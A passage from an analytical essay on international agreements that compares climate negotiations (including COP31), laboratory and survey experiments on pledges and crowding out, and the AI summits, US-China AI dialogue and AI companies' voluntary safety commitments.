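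The European Union refused to accept the weak statement, and Panama and the Marshall Islands also objected. The EU rejected the argument that reaching consensus justifies a weak outcome, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. Governments seldom say this so openly, but the EU could because the Dubai commitment was already stronger. A weaker statement would have been a step backwards, and opponents could have quoted it for years.

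Others thought the European Union had behaved recklessly. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the collapse on its threat to walk out. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and report that many of those countries were willing to adopt the text despite its poor provisions on finance. Jasper Inventor of Greenpeace told reporters that campaigners had stopped a bad deal, but that leaving without any deal was still a failure for the people most exposed to climate change, as quoted in Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

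The parties still agreed on smaller matters, adopting 46 other decisions, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. They settled a long argument about bringing an adaptation fund under the Paris Agreement, and agreed on how to start measuring progress on adaptation. But donors pledged only about 50 million dollars to the fund, which aims to raise at least 1.2 billion by 2029, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). A year earlier, governments had promised to triple their spending on adaptation by 2035, but in Antalya they could not agree on the baseline.

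The parties in Antalya also failed to agree on the decisions most likely to strengthen later pledges. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to a draft on cutting emissions, and the parties reached no consensus on guidance about what each country's pledge should contain. Any one of almost 200 governments can block a decision in this way because the climate parties have never adopted a voting rule. The ozone parties adopted one in 1987 and have since been able to tighten their limits without waiting for the most reluctant member. The climate parties also could not agree on a proposal about how their conference takes decisions, so all three subjects go automatically onto the agenda for the next conference.

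## Experiments and large-sample studies

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same negotiation dozens of times and change a single rule, which is impossible with real negotiations such as the 1992 climate talks. They assign volunteers to the versions at random, so if the results differ by more than chance would explain, the rule change is the likely reason.

The volunteers in these experiments are usually students, who play for small sums and don't answer to voters, ministries or industries. An experiment can show whether a mechanism affects people's behaviour, but the size of an effect among students is weak evidence of its size among governments. Surveys are more directly relevant because they measure the opinions of voters, and sometimes officials, whom governments have to take into account.

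### Raising the stakes slowly

In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested whether groups reach a demanding goal more often if they approach it gradually. They recruited volunteers in Beijing, mostly students, and put them in groups of four. In each period, every player had 20 points and could contribute either a fixed stake or nothing to a common project. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone did not contribute, those who had contributed lost their stake.

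A player who wants to maximize her expected earnings should therefore pay only if she thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that all three others will pay. If she is equally confident in each of them and treats their decisions as independent, she has to be about 79 percent sure of each one. That threshold is the same for a stake of 2 as for a stake of 14, so a lower stake helps only if it makes players more confident that the others will pay.

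| Path of the stakes | Periods 1–6 | Periods 7–12 | Groups in which all four paid in period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 14 | 14 | 3 of 18 |
| Low, then a jump | 2 | 14 | 6 of 18 |
| Gradual | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 14 | 11 of 18 |

The gradual path did best. With so few groups, chance could explain part of the difference between 6 successes and 11, but the difference between 3 and 11 is harder to attribute to chance. Starting small did not help much if a large jump followed, so governments that hope to go straight from a statement of principle to costly cuts may gain little from the first step.

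The researchers then shuffled all the players into new groups. At first, those who had followed the gradual path were 12 percentage points more likely than the others to pay, but they became less willing when their new partners let them down. Trust between governments may fade in a similar way when an election replaces the people who built it.

These results support the incrementalists, but only for problems in which nobody gains by cheating. In this game, a player whose three partners all pay does best by paying too, but a country whose neighbours all cut their pollution may do better by cutting nothing. *Starting Small* used a prisoners' dilemma played twice, in which players can gain by cheating. Players did best when the first round had the smaller stakes, but few cooperated in the round with larger stakes.

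Ye and colleagues cite the 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials as a real-world example of gradual coordination. Governments reached it in steps, after attempts at an immediate treaty had failed. But a country can gain contracts by letting its firms pay bribes while other countries forbid bribery, so the convention's parties faced a temptation that the players in Beijing did not.

Moving quickly can work better than moving gradually. Offerman and van der Veen (2013) ran an experiment in which players received a subsidy for contributing after they had failed to cooperate. When the final subsidy was substantial, introducing it quickly worked better than phasing it in.

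### Whether review changes what people do

*An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) used a game in which players could gain by cheating. Each of five players had five cheap chips, worth €0.10 each, and fifteen expensive ones, worth €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every player €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 lowered the risk of that loss by two percentage points, so the risk was zero at 100 chips.

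Once a group has passed 50 chips, one more expensive chip is worth €0.45 to each player on average, €0.05 directly and €0.40 through the lower risk. The five players together gain €2.25, but the player who contributes the chip pays €1 and gets back only €0.45.

Each group first chose a collective target, and each player then pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. In some groups, players also graded one another on the 1-to-6 scale used in German schools. They did this before contributing, halfway through or at the end, depending on the version of the game. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings. The researchers ran the game with 195 students in 39 groups.

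Review led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but it had much less effect on what they contributed. Grading at the end worked best, with contributions 19 percent higher than without review and an average risk of losing €20 of 62 percent instead of 84. Even this difference was not statistically significant, since a gap at least that large would appear about 11 percent of the time if review made no difference.

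Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, but those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. Early contributions were more informative than high pledges. In the 11 groups that ended with a better than even chance of avoiding the loss, players contributed an average of 12.6 chips each in the first stage, compared with 5.8 in the six groups certain to suffer it. The more successful groups had also chosen higher targets, but by a much smaller proportion, averaging 94 chips compared with 85.

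This gives some support to norm-building, because players who pledged more and expected more of others tended to contribute more. It also supports Gardiner's suspicion of ambitious promises. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm and concluded that governments should add other measures to it rather than abandon it. But the groups without review also had targets and pledges, so the experiment can't show whether a pledging system is better or worse than having none.

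In another, more encouraging laboratory test, players negotiated under a simplified version of Bård Harstad's model of pledge and review, in which each party pledges its own contribution and everyone must accept the whole set before it takes effect. This raised the players' joint earnings in every setting the researchers tried, perhaps because people willing to cooperate if others do could learn about their partners without risk. Under the Paris Agreement, a government has no such chance to withdraw a generous pledge before it counts as a target, even if other governments pledge little.

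### One promise for everyone

Two further experiments compared individual pledges with a single commitment for all parties. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, studied 500 volunteers in Munich. In the three main versions, groups of four players with different resources and interests negotiated over how much to invest in a common project. In one, players set their own commitments, roughly as in Paris. In another, they tried to agree unanimously on a separate figure for each player, as negotiators had attempted for Kyoto. In the third, each player proposed a minimum for everyone who took part, and the lowest proposal became the rule.

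The table shows average promises and investments as a percentage of the level that would have been best for the group.

| What players negotiated | Invested, with promises enforced | Promised, without enforcement | Invested, without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's own commitment | 45 | 65 | 34 |
| A separate figure for each player, agreed by all | 48 | 25 | 34 |
| One minimum for everyone | 83 | 78 | 52 |

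The common minimum works because it changes what a player gets for offering more. The player with the most resources received 0.4 for every unit that anyone invested, so she lost 0.6 if she alone invested one more. But if hers was the lowest of four proposals and she raised it by one unit, all four had to invest one more, and she received 1.6 for the 1 she invested.

Only 43 percent of negotiations over separate figures ended in agreement, because the players had no obvious formula for dividing the effort. When the researchers made all four players identical, equal shares became the natural answer, and negotiating separate figures worked as well as negotiating a common minimum. Governments negotiating the Oslo sulphur protocol also had a formula for dividing the effort, because maps of critical loads showed where cuts would do the most good.

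The experiment gives Gardiner some support on one important point. People would voluntarily accept more than individual pledges, since about as many players chose to join when the negotiations were about a common minimum. But the researchers chose what each group would negotiate about, whereas governments would first have to agree to negotiate a common minimum. The lowest-proposal rule would also achieve little among almost 200 countries if even one insisted on a very low figure. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore suggest starting with a few large economies, much as Downs and colleagues had proposed.

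Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022) tried a more realistic setting in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*. They organised six one-day conferences in Germany and Switzerland with students who took part in simulated UN meetings as a hobby. At each conference, one committee negotiated national emission cuts and another negotiated a uniform carbon price. Each committee had ten delegates representing countries including China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States.

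Of the delegations that negotiated a uniform carbon price, 93 percent supported the final text, compared with 80 percent of the others. Committees that negotiated a price also agreed to cut emissions by about 20 percent, averaged over the targets for 2030, 2040 and 2050, compared with 5 percent for the other committees. With only six conferences, the difference in average cuts was not statistically significant, and 2050 was the only target year with a significant difference. In 2030, emissions would have risen by about 8 percent under either approach, so the uniform price mainly led delegates to promise larger cuts for the distant future.

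The delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia often offered to support the text in return for a lower price. The researchers who watched the negotiations thought the other countries would probably have set a much higher price, especially for 2030, if the reluctant ones had stayed out. The organisers had also removed much of the difficulty by settling points that real governments would have to negotiate. They told delegates that governments had already agreed to have a uniform price, that commitments would be binding, and that a border tax would protect members from cheaper imports.

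### Whether a weak measure reduces support for a strong one

The best-controlled evidence on crowding out concerns domestic policy. In six experiments published in 2019, researchers tested whether a *nudge*, a measure that steers people's choices without forbidding anything or charging them more, reduces support for a carbon tax. The nudge would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

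In the first experiment, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. When the carbon tax was the only option, 70 percent chose it. When they could adopt the tax, the nudge or both, 55 percent chose the tax, either alone or with the nudge. A replication with 800 people found smaller drops of about 8 percentage points, which were not statistically significant. In another experiment, the green nudge lowered support for a tax described as more painful from 45 to 26 percent. Support was 44 percent when the other option was a nudge to save for retirement, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

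The researchers also surveyed 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in roles that influenced policy. Support for the carbon tax was 76 percent among those asked about it first and 59 percent among those asked about the nudge first. This suggests that expertise is not enough to prevent crowding out.

In the last experiment, the researchers found two ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70 percent when people considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. It rose to 72 percent if the researchers explained how little the nudge would reduce emissions, and to 73 percent if they explained that revenue from the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes. Neither explanation significantly changed support for the nudge.

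If the same is true of treaties, governments could reduce the risk of crowding out by saying plainly how far a weak agreement falls short. They did this in the decision that adopted the Paris Agreement, which noted that countries' pledges would leave emissions in 2030 well above a path that limits warming to 2°C. But far more people will have heard leaders celebrate the agreement than read that part of the decision.

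People's own actions can have a similar effect to a nudge. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), the political scientist Seth Werfel reported survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. He asked randomly chosen respondents to list what they had done to save energy since the Fukushima nuclear accident. They were then less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among people who had done more. Werfel thought that listing their efforts gave people the impression that progress was sufficient.

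In *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), researchers in New Zealand studied 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Some owners first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste to limit climate change. According to Landcare Research, this reduced their support for climate policy in agriculture but had less effect on their support for policies to protect wildlife.

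Not all studies find crowding out. *Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only when the policy was described as costly to individuals and not to industry, and even then only under certain conditions. Raimi's (2021) review of this research, *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, advises campaigners to present small actions as steps towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. Defenders of weak agreements present them the same way. The advice may work when people keep the larger goal in mind, but Gardiner complains that leaders describe each step as a victory.

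Malhotra, Monin and Tomz studied a question closer to the politics of weak agreements in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). They asked American voters, environmental activists and government officials about industries whose firms had voluntarily limited their pollution. Even fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every firm in an industry took part. A treaty that almost every country has joined might reassure people in the same way, even if it requires little.

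An agreement can also increase support for doing more. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, ran survey experiments in the United States about the Paris Agreement. Criticism from other countries made Americans more willing to comply. The effect was largest when the government had kept part of its promise, although the government could weaken it by defending its record. This supports the argument that a government's promise helps its critics because they can cite it against the government.

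None of these surveys can show which effect is stronger in practice, because they mostly measure opinions within minutes, while a weak agreement may influence politics for decades. If voters forget a nudge by the following week, it has not caused them to lose interest in a tax in any lasting way. But politicians can repeat a reassuring message for years, which no survey experiment reproduces.

### What hundreds of treaties show

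In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaty effects and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. In the other fields, including the environment, human rights and security, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve results. The discouraging results on the Convention on the Rights of the Child come from the same paper.

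This is evidence against expecting much from an unenforced agreement, but it doesn't refute the stepping-stone argument. A framework convention may do nothing about pollution and still lead to a protocol that does, yet it would look like a failure in a study of the convention's effects alone. The treaties that governments choose to enforce may also be the ones they already meant to keep. Hoffman and colleagues found that successful treaties seemed to work through social pressure and shared norms more than through slow legal processes, which fits part of the case for norm-building.

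Governments often defend weak terms by arguing that stronger ones would drive countries away. Bernauer and colleagues tested this argument on more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement did not seem to deter countries. Treaties that offered assistance attracted substantially more members, as the Montreal Protocol did after governments created the Multilateral Fund. Provisions for settling disputes also seemed to attract members.

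These results suggest that governments can often add inspections or penalties to a first agreement without losing members. But negotiators don't add such provisions at random, and may include them mainly where they already know that countries will accept them. If so, the data would not show the countries that enforcement would have driven away from other agreements.

Michael Gilligan's theoretical paper *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) showed that the supposed trade-off depends on assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. In the earlier example of five countries willing to cut a pollutant by 40, 35, 30, 15 and 5 percent, all five can join if each commits to its own figure. The average cut is then 25 percent, more than the 18 percent that three founders could achieve alone.

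That calculation treats each country's willingness as fixed. In the Munich experiment, players who set their own commitments invested much less than those who negotiated a common minimum, because offering more did not oblige anyone else to match it. If governments behave the same way, the country willing to cut by 40 percent may offer less once it sees a neighbour join with a cut of 5 percent.

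## AI agreements between governments

Since November 2023, governments have issued joint declarations on artificial intelligence at four international summits. None of them requires a country to limit anything or to match what another country does. It is too early to know where the declarations will lead, but we can already see whether governments' safety promises have grown stronger and which institutions have continued after the summits.

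### From Bletchley to Geneva

Britain hosted the first summit, on the safety of *frontier AI* (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that these systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which could differ according to circumstances. They set no limit on any system and no deadline beyond meeting again in 2024.

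Only ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) does not list China as a signatory. The leaders agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union made a more concrete promise to try to define thresholds at which an AI system's risks would be severe unless reduced. They hoped to discuss proposals before the next summit. Shared thresholds could have formed the basis for a common limit, as critical loads did for sulphur.

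The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds. According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories' priorities included access to AI in poorer countries, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. On safety, they praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to reliable information. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reported that China signed but the United States and Britain did not. Their reasons differed. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government complained that the text contained too little about national security and how global governance would work in practice.

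Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, as did China and Russia. The text published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never "safety". A short passage on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Endorsements soon rose from 88 to 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

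| Summit | Who signed | Main subject | What they promised on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Risks of frontier AI | Shared research and national policies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Cooperation between safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Public benefit and access | Continued work on transparency and information |
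| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Development and wider access | No new commitment |

The safety promises became slightly more specific at Seoul, then weaker, and the summits turned to another subject. The text that required the least on safety drew the widest support, as we would expect if stronger agreements attract fewer participants. But four summits are too few to test that idea, and the hosts had different aims. France wanted investment and open AI models, and India wanted the technology to reach developing countries.

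The summit series drifted easily because governments at Bletchley agreed only to meet again, which left each host free to choose a new subject. By contrast, the 1992 climate convention had a review clause, and the ozone negotiators had a target date for a protocol.

The summits are also getting further apart. Bletchley and Seoul were less than seven months apart, Seoul and Paris nine, and Paris and New Delhi twelve. The next one will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, sixteen months after New Delhi. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), safe use of AI will be part of one of the summit's two priorities. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

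### What has lasted

The most useful results of the early summits are probably the safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Britain launched the first one at the time of the Bletchley summit, according to a UK ministerial statement, and the United States announced its own that same week. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed in 2024. That November, nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of the network of institutes they had promised at the Seoul summit.

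The institutes continued after the change of subject, but two dropped "safety" from their names. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network of institutes also dropped the word from its name.

The institutes do for AI some of what the EMEP stations did for acid rain, because they give governments evidence that doesn't come only from the companies concerned. But a station can measure sulphur in Norwegian rain without permission from a British power company. The British institute can test an unreleased AI system only if the developer provides access, which no law requires. A company that expected an embarrassing result could therefore refuse, and governments would lack the evidence when they most needed it.

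Governments also agreed at Bletchley to support a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It became the *International AI Safety Report*, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises research on what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and how effective known safeguards are, but it doesn't recommend policies. It makes it harder for ministers to claim they didn't know about the risks, although they can still cite its many uncertainties as a reason to wait.

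In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a second scientific body, this one a panel of 40 experts, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can describe evidence but not prescribe policy. The Dialogue can't make binding decisions, so it is close to what Dimitrov calls an empty institution. It could still be useful to countries that have no say in how AI companies or the two leading powers behave. Nobody appears to have given up a stronger proposal to create the Dialogue.

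The only binding AI treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the European Union. Its framework convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union were among the first to sign. The parties must ensure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. A year after it opened for signature, too few had ratified it.

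The convention doesn't cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. Governments must apply its principles to their own agencies, but each may choose another way to address risks from private companies. The convention is binding but requires little on frontier AI, because private companies build the most capable systems and some of the dangers could arise before release.

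The summits also left out military uses. A note to the Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with the previous summits. The UN panel and Dialogue are also limited to civil uses. That leaves managing the military risks largely to the governments with the most capable weapons.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

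American and Chinese officials first held formal talks about AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the talks did not become regular, and President Trump had to start again.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). They held the first session during trade talks that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 and 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

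The American and Chinese announcements differed in minor ways, which suggests that the two sides had not settled on one detailed text. The Americans called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said that the next exchange would take place by November. China called them the "AI Dialogue" and said that the exchange would take place in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

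Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

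VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader and vaguer remark by Xi, reported by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it. They would have to decide which actions count as major, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds counts as involved.

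The understanding may also require little of either government. Few commanders want to hand a major operation to a machine, so each government has probably agreed to something it already intended to do. Both can still automate a great deal below that level. In September, the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

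The incident channel has more promise as a trial of the kind incrementalists recommend, because admitting an accident is embarrassing and could reveal secrets. Suppose American officials think it is 50 percent likely that China is serious about managing these risks. Suppose also that a serious government would report 80 percent of its grave incidents, and an insincere one 20 percent. If American officials learn of two Chinese incidents from their own sources, they should raise their estimate to about 94 percent if China had reported both, and lower it to about 6 percent if it had reported neither. The test works only if American officials can discover incidents without relying on China's reports.

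*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before such an emergency. That seems right, but a channel for discussing accidents does not by itself make them less likely. Bessent said in the same November interview that the United States had to stay ahead of China in AI, and his government had just tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

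### Whether to repair the old institutions or build new ones

Scholars of AI governance disagree about whether governments should try to strengthen this collection of summits, panels and talks or replace it. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, favour strengthening it by improving the capacities of existing institutions and the coordination between them. They describe the current arrangements as a weak regime complex, but argue that competition between states, disagreement over priorities and dysfunctional international institutions make an ambitious new body unrealistic. They think improving existing institutions could lead to changes that reinforce one another, and that a flexible arrangement suits a fast-changing technology.

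In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared the options using the history of trade, environmental and security treaties, and were more open to a central institution. A central body could have more political influence and avoid duplicated work, and it would make it harder for governments to take each dispute to whichever forum suited them. But it could be slow to create and adapt. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but that locking in a bad one could be worse. They therefore wanted researchers to monitor whether the scattered institutions were starting to work together.

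By late 2026 governments showed signs of dividing into two groups on AI, but also of cooperating across the divide. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, and it soon had 37 members, mostly developing countries. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding group of 26 signatories that aims to secure supplies for the AI industry and reduce dependence on China. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* compares the two groups to Cold War blocs, but points out that Kazakhstan belongs to both and Australia signed a Pax Silica declaration and agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety within days of each other. By Keohane and Victor's criteria, the regime complex for AI would score poorly on coherence, and hardly anyone in it can penalise a member for failing to act.

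*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty modelled on Vienna and Rio, which would set common aims and procedures and let governments add protocols on particular problems. Such a treaty could prevent some of the drift seen at the summits by establishing a permanent agenda, a secretariat and a date for reviewing promises. But on ozone, the negotiating mandate and deadline probably helped more than the convention itself, and governments could agree on a mandate and deadline for AI without waiting for a treaty.

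Some researchers and campaigners want a binding limit from the start. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train AI systems and monitor advanced chips to enforce the cap. In November 2026, the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said these steps could not wait until 2027.

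Their main argument is that governments can't learn from a mistake that permanently ends human control. If the danger is real and close, an agreement that only prepares for a stronger one may come too late, even if it works as intended. Their opponents doubt the danger is so close, or fear that one side would cheat while the other paused. The politics are also unfavourable. Trump says he wants "moderate regulations" and has agreed with Xi on some joint guardrails, but he also opposes what he calls globalist regulation and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

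### What the declarations changed

The clearest result of the Bletchley summit is the science report, which governments agreed on there. The British and American institutes are less clearly a result, because both governments had prepared them beforehand, and President Biden had signed an order on AI safety two days before the summit. But the summit gave officials a deadline, and the countries that set up institutes later joined an arrangement that the meetings had made respectable.

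There is less evidence that the declarations have made people complacent. Public concern about nuclear weapons fell in the United States after the partial test ban, but calls to regulate AI grew in the weeks before the American and Chinese announcement in September 2026. Governments might still use a summit or a dialogue to justify doing nothing more, and companies might use their own promises or that month's White House accord in the same way. To show that the declarations caused delay, a critic would have to find a law or treaty that lost support because of them.

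Other changes between the summits explain the weaker promises better than any harm done by the Bletchley text. Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit and opposed much of his predecessor's approach to AI. AI also became more valuable, which gave every government a stronger reason to attract investment. Future progress may also have other causes, such as an accident or a warning from AI companies.

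The Bletchley Declaration probably didn't displace a binding treaty on frontier AI, because none was close to adoption in 2023. Governments more plausibly lost the thresholds promised in Seoul. Ministers from 27 countries had agreed to work on them, but there was still no common figure by the Paris summit. Even common thresholds would not have been binding, but governments would have had a definite standard to strengthen, and critics could have quoted it.

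### How much time a slow sequence would take

Three years after Bletchley, governments don't seem unusually slow by the standards of earlier treaties. They took about two and a half years to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, more than five from the climate convention to the Kyoto Protocol, and six from the acid rain convention to the Helsinki Protocol. But AI, unlike the refrigerants covered by the Montreal Protocol, becomes more capable while governments negotiate.

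METR, a Californian organisation that tests AI systems, measures this change by how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the systems can complete half the time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and progress has since been faster. Even at the older pace, the tasks would have become about 15 times longer between Bletchley and New Delhi. Over a period as long as the five years between Vienna and the London phase-out, they would become about 500 times longer, or about 55,000 times longer if the length doubled every four months.

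Such growth may not continue for five years, and danger doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the tasks a system can complete. But at that pace, a limit that governments set for today's systems could be obsolete before enough parliaments ratified it, which is why a procedure for changing an agreement matters so much. The adjustment procedure in the Montreal Protocol, which lets the parties tighten a limit without a new ratification, would suit AI better than a series of separate treaties.

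Short deadlines also weaken the case for relying on a stepping stone. Suppose that only a strong agreement within five years would help. In the first section's example, a weak agreement that doubles the yearly chance of a strong one raises the probability of reaching it in time from 23 to 41 percent, so the countries will still probably fail. If the weak agreement causes delay at first and helps only after those five years, it lowers the chance of reaching a strong agreement in time.

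An attempt at a strong agreement wouldn't necessarily do better. If governments spend five years on a treaty that has almost no chance, they may end up with neither a treaty nor the testing institutes and incident reports that a weak agreement could have produced. The speed of AI development is a better reason to pursue both kinds of agreement at once, and to avoid weak ones that require no work.

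Governments could move faster on AI than they did on climate change, because a handful of companies, mainly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, using chips that few firms can make. Two governments could therefore agree on a limit and admit others later, as Downs and colleagues suggested for other problems. The partial test ban also began with a few governments, but it left out the tests that were hard to detect. A limit on AI would depend on whether each side could detect cheating, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what people use them for.

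### Who would bear the harm

Gardiner's account of delay assumes that people leave the harm from their choices to later generations. Many people who warn about advanced AI think it could cause a catastrophe within years or decades, which would harm today's leaders and voters too. If they are right, people now have a selfish reason to accept a strong agreement on AI. They lack such a reason for much of the damage from climate change.

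How far this weakens the parallel depends on the size of the risk. Suppose people now alive would lose 4 units of benefits from AI under a strong agreement. In a catastrophe, they would lose 100 units and later generations would lose 900. If the agreement removes a 10 percent risk, it is worth 10 units to the living, who should accept it even if they care about nobody else. If it removes a 1 percent risk, it is worth only 1 unit to them, so they will refuse it if they care only about themselves. Gardiner's problem then applies almost unchanged, because the agreement is worth 10 units when later generations are counted, more than the 4 units the living would lose.

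His version with elite bias does not require a delay between generations. Leaders who look only as far as the next election may prefer income from AI now to protection against a disaster that will probably happen under someone else, if at all. Trump told a reporter after Shenzhen that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Weighing costs in that way is not corrupt in itself, but it becomes a shadow solution if leaders accept only the measures that protect that value and present them as an answer to the danger.

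People can also hold governments to their word, for example by quoting the acknowledgement of possible catastrophic harm that the United States and China endorsed in the Bletchley Declaration. But the declaration contains few promises that a government could clearly be caught breaking. Citizens could more easily use an agreement that required governments to publish test results or report incidents by a fixed date.

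## AI companies' voluntary commitments

Several AI companies promised to publish safety information before any law required it, and lawmakers in the United States and Europe have since made parts of those promises binding. This short history offers some of the best evidence on whether weak commitments about AI lead to stronger ones. It may not apply to treaties, because nobody can impose rules on an unwilling country the way a legislature can on an unwilling company.

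### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders probe their models for dangers (*red-teaming*), to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect unreleased models' *weights*, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy.

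The White House presented the voluntary commitments as a first step. A September 2023 fact sheet, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, described them as something companies could do immediately while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action". The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, but President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025.

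Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made a second set of promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

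The companies' commitments were more definite than anything governments had promised at Bletchley or Seoul. But each company set its own thresholds, and some were extending policies they already had. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework that December.

### How well they kept their promises

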